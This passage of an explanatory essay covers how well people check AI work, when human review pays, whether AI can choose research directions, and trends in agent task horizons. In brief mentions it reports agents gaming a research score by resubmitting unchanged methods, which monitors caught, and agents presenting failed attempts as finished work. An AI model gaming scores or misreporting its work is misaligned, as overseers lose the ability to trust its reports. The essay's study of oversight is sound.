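| 6 | Conclusions from experiments | Independent reruns, if the records exist | Fair comparisons, selective reporting and interpretation |
| 7 | Designs and strategies meant to last for years | Very little before the results arrive | Almost all of the judgment |

The first row is already true, and the Claude Code team has reached the third for changes it classifies as low-risk. Work can also move up the table. For example, if a research agent keeps its random seeds and a record of every run, including the failures, another system can repeat the experiment and look for the thirty-nine runs left out of the paper.

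## How good are people at checking, and when does a human check stop paying?

When no test or proof can settle whether work is right, companies rely on people to catch the mistakes. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this often goes badly, using the example of industrial plants. Engineers automate every task they can, which leaves the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are rare and usually strange, so handling one takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But operators used to build that skill through the daily work that the machine now does.

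Operators also lose track of what a plant is doing when a machine runs it. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time for that. An engineer is in much the same position when an agent stops for instructions after working alone for six hours.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

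Her most serious irony is that a company installs a machine because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it has decided well. The person can't repeat the machine's work in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. At the online shop, a ten-minute rule for spotting duplicate payments looks acceptable, so a person could approve it even if it were wrong.

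Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, and not all of this applies to software. An engineer can review a pull request at her own pace and take breaks. The half-hour limit applies better to someone monitoring a graph of charges or watching an agent work.

### What people miss when a machine is helping

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias in 80 students with a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always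 right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But a machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have got 88 right. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but mishandled about five of the 88 events it got right, so their checking added less than one correct response per 100 events.

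In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about automation bias cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events. Software companies rely heavily on the remedies that failed, such as a second approver or a reminder to review carefully. But the students were earning course credit and had little at stake, so professionals might respond better.

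In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability helps professional pilots in simulated flights. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling responsible makes people careful, or that careful people tend to feel responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier's group as evidence that accountability improves checking, and expect audits to have that effect. The pilot results only partly support this, because audits impose accountability from outside.

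The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared. Similarly, a reviewer may say she checked the payment rule, and sincerely believe it, when she did not.

A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people get so many permission requests that they start granting them unread. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, perhaps out of habit and perhaps because most prompts are harmless. A company could find out which by planting a few bad requests and counting how many users approve. But it would have to do this sparingly, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially increases its failures.

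### Reviewing AI-written code and messages

Recent experiments with AI-written work have found low detection rates too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. Half the assertions were wrong.

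In one of the study's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI's assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would miss two separate 5s. The shop's ten-minute rule makes much the same mistake when it treats two identical gift-card orders as one.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases, so a manager could not have used it to decide which approvals to trust. Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations made the programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. This is a reason to be wary of the summaries that agents attach to their pull requests.

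The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and current models would probably write fewer bad ones. People wouldn't necessarily catch more of them, because the remaining mistakes may be subtler. The programmers also had no colleagues to ask and could expect plenty of errors, unlike a reviewer at work.

Doctors did no better with AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, which suggests a detection rate of 25% to 35%. All but one sent at least one message that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

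The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A larger share of the errors survived, so some doctors must have edited a draft but left its error in place. A company that treats edits or comments as evidence of careful review would have counted those drafts as carefully reviewed.

Checking can also take longer than doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would need to write their own.

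Many of these tasks are artificial, a weakness that Dhanorkar and colleagues see in most experiments on human oversight. A doctor who knows the patient, or an engineer who has worked on the same payment system for five years, has information the participants lacked. The experiments are good evidence that people miss many errors while feeling confident, but their exact detection rates aren't a reliable estimate for a particular workplace.

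### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

Even a reviewer who misses half the errors might improve the final result, as long as she doesn't introduce many of her own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at this using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

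On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of results for whichever did better alone. The combination did beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64, so adding AI helped more than adding people did.

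The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where someone picks from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons it could have been due to chance. Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

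Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same method for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to change, so they change some that were correct. If so, a reviewer can become harmful as AI improves, even if her own ability stays the same.

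Results varied widely around the average, though, and the experiments predate today's agents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. But a code reviewer usually sends a doubtful change back, and the author or the agent can explain why it was right, so a wrong objection takes time but doesn't necessarily make the code worse. The experiments also measured average performance, whereas many companies keep a reviewer mainly to prevent the occasional disaster.

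### What happened in chess

Chess has already crossed that divide. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a person with a chess engine could beat an engine alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the engines.

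Chess engines kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so human help can hardly make a difference. People could therefore improve on an engine's play for perhaps 15 or 20 years.

Applying that timetable to other work would be a mistake. The rules of chess define a win completely, and the board shows everything a player needs to know. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. People can test whether human help still matters by having a mixed team play an engine and counting the points. The shop's engineer, by contrast, knows that some customers buy two identical gift cards, which an agent may have no way of learning from the code. Chess is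 a good reason to expect human help to fade when success is clear and easy to measure, but it is weak evidence about work in which someone still has to decide what success means.

### A break-even rule

A company can compare the value of a check with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

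*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the shop's reviewer catches 60% of errors and each review costs $80 of her time. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Loss from a missed error | Chance of an error | Expected saving | Does an $80 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | $120 | Yes |
| $2,000 | 5% | $60 | No |
| $200,000 | 0.07% | $84 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 0.05% | $60 | No |

Checking for a $2,000 error stops paying when *p* falls below about 6.7%. For a $200,000 error, the check pays until *p* falls to about 0.07%, or one change in 1,500. As agents improve, a company could therefore stop reviewing minor changes long before it stops reviewing changes to card security, even if the same person reviews both.

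The chance of an error, *p*, has to be measured after the tests and automated reviewers have run. If they remove half the errors, *p* might fall from 10% to 5%, and a human check for a $2,000 error would no longer be worth its cost. Longer changes can also make the check not worth its cost, because they raise *c*. If a change is 65% longer and the reviewer reads all of it, the cost of her check rises from $80 to $132, which is more than the $120 it saves at *p* = 10%.

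### Rarer errors and false alarms

The rule treats *d* as fixed, but people probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Skitka found some evidence of this. Students followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions if they thought it gave them more often. If the shop's reviewer catches 60% of errors when one change in ten is faulty, she might catch only 20% when one in a hundred is. If each missed error loses the shop $20,000, her check in the second case is worth $40, half of what it costs. It would be worth $120 if she still caught 60%.

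A check can also pay for itself and still leave most of the risk. If one change in a hundred contains an error that would cost $200,000, and the reviewer catches 20% of these errors, her $80 check saves an average of $400 per change. The errors she misses still cost an average of $1,600 per change, so the shop should keep the check but not rely on it.

Reviewers also reject good work, which someone then has to defend or redo. If *f* is the share of good work that they wrongly reject and *R* is the cost of each wrong rejection, the check pays when

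*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied caught 49% of wrong assertions and rejected 26% of right ones. If each change had a 10% chance of a $2,000 error, a reviewer with those rates would save an average of $98 per change, more than the $80 she costs. But if each wrong rejection costs $100, the total cost rises to about $103 per change and the check loses money.

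These wrong rejections add up because most of the work is good. If 100 of 1,000 changes were faulty, the same reviewer would catch 49 of them and reject 234 good ones. About five out of six of her objections would be mistaken, and colleagues might reasonably start to ignore them. About 7% of the changes she approved would still be faulty, compared with 10% before her review.

When checking everything is no longer worthwhile, a company can check a random sample thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues consider audits of whether staff understand their AI-assisted work, and calculate how many are needed to find at least one failure. If 25% of the work would fail, nine audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure; if 5% would fail, it takes 45. By the same calculation, it would take about 2,300 if one piece in a thousand would fail. A small sample can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it will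 probably miss a rare one, such as a single change that leaks a shop's card numbers.

The rule also leaves out some reasons to keep a reviewer. The law may require one, and reviewing gives people practice they could otherwise lose.

### Where human checks should last longest

On this reasoning, people should keep checking longest where a missed error would do great damage or be impossible to undo, and where the reviewer knows something the AI system doesn't. Routine, reversible software changes meet neither condition. Most internal drafts and summaries don't either, since a reader can usually ask for a correction. Checking such work could stop being worth the effort even while AI systems still make a fair number of mistakes.

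Medicine meets both conditions. Suppose a doctor catches 30% of the errors in AI-drafted advice, each check costs $10 of her time, and a missed error does $50,000 of harm on average. Checking would pay for itself as long as at least one draft in 1,500 contained an error. But the doctor would still miss 70% of errors, so hospitals have good reason to improve the check as well as keep it. One option is to give the AI only the parts of the job that it does better than the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this, and the average gain across them, 0.22, was too uncertain to show whether it helps.

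Software that controls money, access or private data also meets both conditions, at least for the rules it follows. The shop could stop reviewing most of its payment code and still have a person approve the rule for what counts as a duplicate payment. That rule takes a few minutes to check and affects every customer.

Experimental science should also keep human checks for a long time, because a false result can waste years of other people's work. Ding and colleagues describe two cases. ChemCrow's developers, who built an AI system that uses chemistry tools, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. Both cases involved older AI systems, and a better model might avoid those mistakes, but someone would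 still need to know the field well enough to notice that an identification looked wrong.

The rule gives no clear answer for long-term strategy. A bad plan can cause enormous losses, but nobody finds out for years whether the reviewers caught its mistakes, so *d* is unknown.

High stakes don't justify a human check if the person has no time to act. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors. An operator can't work out what is happening in that time, so *d* is close to zero however large the loss. She concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this isn't possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

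## Can AI systems decide what to work on?

Deciding what to work on is the job people most often expect to keep, and people still set the research priorities at OpenAI. Anthropic believes people are still better than its models at research taste, which means judging which problems are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Some of these decisions are much bigger than others. An engineer investigating the online shop's double charges has to decide whether to search the phone logs or the bank's records next. Her manager has to decide whether the engineer should spend a week on double charges when the checkout page is also slow. Somebody also has to decide how many legitimate orders the shop should refuse to prevent one double charge. An AI system could become very good at choosing the next step without being able to make the other two decisions.

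### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in research, using real sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher with an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

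That is a gain of about 17 wins. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so Opus 4.5's choices were roughly level with the researchers' and Mythos Preview's were ahead.

But those choices were a low bar, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If a fraction *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours, a model with these win rates would beat her on

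0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all her decisions. This exceeds one half only when *q* is above 0.68, so she would have to go astray more than two-thirds of the time before the model's proposals won more often than hers. Counting wins ignores their size, though, and avoiding a single detour could save days. A model could therefore be valuable as a second opinion, but the researcher would have to know when to take its advice, and in a live session nobody marks the detours in advance.

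Knowing the outcome helps the judge recognise what the problem really was, but it also makes any proposal that resembles the eventual solution look good. Nobody carried out the proposals to see where they would have led. A Claude judge may also favour the way Claude models reason. The 20% result rules out the judge always preferring Claude, but not a milder bias, because in those cases the judge knew that the researcher's move had worked.

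### Answering an open question

A study involves hundreds of such steps, and someone has to notice when they aren't leading to a useful result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can do this, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

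They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI use and rented chips for experiments.

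The AI systems did all the engineering, except that people had to patch one fault in the systems' own software. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, wrote that the agent had tried a few warning signals without success and then concluded that none could work, which he called "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

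The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas. They then discarded the ambitious ones after small tests, often on artificial data. Africa said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly just added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

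A rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them toward a negative result when they had nothing better. However, the reviewers' objections are specific and would be serious whoever had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

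### Working toward a measure that people have chosen

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in another project published that summer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to run agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of AI models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents tested each method by training a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

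The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was picked from roughly 150. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

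In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups ended up with similar scores, so the agents no longer seemed to need a person to choose the method for this kind of problem.

The agents did need people to choose the problem and the measure of success. Chen and colleagues picked the failures, the benchmarks and the side effects that would disqualify a method. Their way of averaging scores also reflected a preference. Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, while another closes 30% on all three. With an ordinary average, the first method wins, 40% to 30%. The team used the geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, so the first method scores zero and the second 30%. Agents would pursue different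 methods under the two formulas, and they can't determine which formula is right by running more experiments.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules in an earlier Anthropic project, which studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

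The agents in Chen's project learned after each attempt whether it had worked, while those in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what evidence would settle the question. The tasks and the agents' software differed too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a reliable score is the most likely reason the same model did so much better in Chen's project. The score also had to be protected from cheating, which monitors caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

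### Choosing the question

Neither project let the agents pick the question. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research. It compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in those areas between January and August 2026. The yardstick was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.

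On average, the agents reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They often found the problems that researchers went on to study, but rarely the approaches those researchers used. The agents still fell short of the human level when the set of proposals was made up to 17 times larger.

Resemblance to human research is a debatable measure of taste, since an agent would get no credit for a brilliant question nobody else had thought of. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review proposals without knowing their source. Those with no human counterpart did worst, so few of them were good ideas that people had missed. But the agents were at a disadvantage, because the human authors could react to events in 2026. Several of the six models were also smaller, cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models might score higher.

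### Can research taste be trained?

Anthropic suggests that taste "might be just another AI capability" that systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. People learn taste partly by seeing which projects succeed and hearing what colleagues think of them. An AI system could in principle learn from far more projects than any person sees in a career.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations, using about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date. Training raised one model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 82%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. The team then used this model as a judge to train another model to propose ideas.

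Citations are a poor measure of a paper's worth, though, because a paper can be cited for being fashionable. Judging a finished paper is also easier than choosing a project, because the abstract usually reveals that the method worked, which is what a researcher most wants to know before spending a year on it. Tong and colleagues show that a model can learn what a research community rewards, which is only part of taste.

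The main obstacle to learning the rest is feedback, which is often slow. Chen's agents could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train. If each result took a year, five agents working in parallel would need 30 years to try as many. Feedback on big decisions is also scarce, because a company makes few of them and sees only the outcome of the option it picks.

People also dispute what good work is. When Epoch AI listed the tasks in AI research, it split the ones that need taste into finer categories because people disagree about to what extent AI can do them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) similarly says that companies struggle to train AI to write well because they struggle to measure the quality of writing. The author gave Claude about forty comments on an article over two rounds and still preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

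*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem. It argues that research on making AI safe includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. If reviewers miss these errors and approve the work, training an agent on their approval would teach it to keep making them.

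When experiments take little compute, agents may not need to be as good at choosing ideas, because they can try more of them. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's does. With ten attempts each, the researcher has an 89% chance of at least one success and the agent has an 18% chance. With 150 attempts, the agent's chance rises to 95%. Anthropic makes a similar argument, that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with only rare flashes of insight. This is plausible for small experiments. But if a single test occupies thousands of chips for a month, nobody can run 150 of them, and a person who chooses well remains valuable for longer.

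### Deciding what is worth wanting

Some decisions would still depend on people even if AI systems had excellent taste. Suppose the shop's agent has tested two rules for spotting duplicate payments. For every 10,000 orders, the strict rule lets through one double charge and refuses 20 honest orders. The loose rule lets through six double charges and refuses two honest orders. If a double charge is *w* times as bad as a refused order, the strict rule is better when

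*w* + 20 < 6*w* + 2,

which means when *w* is above 3.6. A more capable agent can measure the error rates more accurately, or invent a rule that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. But as long as some trade-off remains, it needs a value for *w*, and that depends on what the shop and its customers care about.

Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach at a business school, predict in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity* that people's last job will be telling AI what they want and when. They expect even this job to end once computers understand people completely. An agent could learn a lot about *w* from the shop's past refunds and complaints, and might predict the owner's answer better than her staff could.

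However, predicting a preference doesn't replace it. A waiter who has guessed a regular's order correctly for ten years is still wrong if she wants something else today. The shop's owner can change her mind after meeting an angry customer, and the agent's estimate of *w* then has to change too. Even perfect predictions of what each person wants don't settle whose wishes should count when people disagree. For example, the owner may want fewer refunds while her customers want fewer refused orders.

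None of this guarantees people much work. The owner might set *w* in a minute, and agents could apply it to millions of payments. She might also never set it, because nobody asked her. The agent would still have to pick a rule, as it did with the ten-minute rule, and her shop would run on a preference she had never expressed.

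## What do trends in task length imply for how often a person must step in?

How often a person has to step in depends partly on how much work an agent can do before it goes wrong. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the right file out of four, takes a person about three seconds. Converting a dataset from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

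For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times in which skilled people completed them, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. METR then fitted a curve to each system's scores:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

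### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4 (March 2023) had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It also warned on its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

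In November 2026, METR published a new version that adds much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are around four months, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update.

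In a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days, 8-fold if it doubled every four months and 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months. The 89-day estimate covers a short period, so a few unusual models can shift it a lot. Four months is probably the safest figure for recent progress on METR's tasks.

### What a higher success rate costs

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes when it first tested the model in 2025. On the same tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

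Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate "a low bar" and objects that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

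The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to fill the gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. A task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

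success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 71% of six-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would always be 0.32*h*, which for Opus 4.5 is 93 minutes. The measured 27 minutes is less than a third of that, so the model was much too generous in this case. It is still useful for seeing how quickly the demands grow:

| Success rate needed | Longest task for an agent with a 12-hour horizon | Horizon needed for 8-hour tasks | Doublings from 12 hours |
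|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 25 hours | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 53 hours | 2.1 |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 108 hours | 3.2 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 552 hours | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 5,542 hours | 8.9 |

The online shop can give this agent half a day's work at a time if it accepts one failure in five, but someone has to check after every ten minutes' worth of work if it accepts only one in a hundred. Cutting failures tenfold takes about 3.3 more doublings of the task length the agent can handle, or 13 months at four months per doubling.

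### More agents, more interruptions

In Ord's model, an agent that resumes after each failure completes an average of 1.44 times its horizon in work between failures. That is about 17 hours for a 12-hour horizon and about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, for a 552-hour horizon.

These are hours of human work, though, and METR finds that agents typically finish several times faster than people. At five times human speed, the agent with the 12-hour horizon would fail about every three and a half hours. Someone running 64 such agents at once, as Jarred Sumner did when he rewrote Bun, would face a failure about every three minutes. If people use better agents to take on more work, they may step in less often per task but just as often per day.

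### When could an agent do a day's work 99 times in 100?

A date for this follows from the 552 hours in the table, a starting horizon and a doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to double 5.5 times. The calculation is only an illustration, and the shape of the success curve matters at least as much as the speed of progress. If METR's own formula replaces Ord's, and *β* is set to match Opus 4.5's two horizons, the agent needs a horizon of about 20,700 hours, which takes 10.7 doublings:

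| Doubling time | Ord's model | Curve matched to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4 months | Late 2027 | Autumn 2029 |
| 7 months | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The right-hand column extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, and Opus 4.5 may be an unusually uneven model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 4 hours, about a quarter of its 16-hour 50% horizon. With that ratio, the required 50% horizon under METR's formula is 792 hours. If horizons double every four months, this moves the date only from late 2027 to early 2028.

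The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Ord's model with a four-month doubling time, that interval gives dates from early 2027 (at the upper end) to spring 2028 (at the lower end). The November figure for GPT-6 Astra changes little. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon needs 3.8 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take almost 14 months, until about January 2028.

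### Are some tasks much riskier than others?

Ord's model assumes that an agent's rate of failure stays constant throughout a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this by making the same kinds of task longer. A constant rate fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In the other eight, the success rate typically held up until the task reached a critical length, then dropped sharply.

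Ord himself later concluded from METR's data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon on half of its tasks and a 100-hour horizon on the other half. It succeeds on about 75% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to every task, it would succeed on only 10% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 47%, because it still completes nearly all of the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task.

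There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be about 60%.

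A company using an agent like this would waste much of its reviewer's time by checking every task at regular intervals. It would do better to learn which kinds of task the agent reliably completes and check mainly the others. Rerunning a task helps little when the agent fails it every time. METR detects these failures because a program scores each attempt, but in ordinary use the agent may present every failed attempt as finished work.

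### Few long tasks, and some cheating

Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has few long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, results on a few tasks can move its horizon by many hours. METR's David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices in the analysis also matter more when few unsolved tasks remain. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

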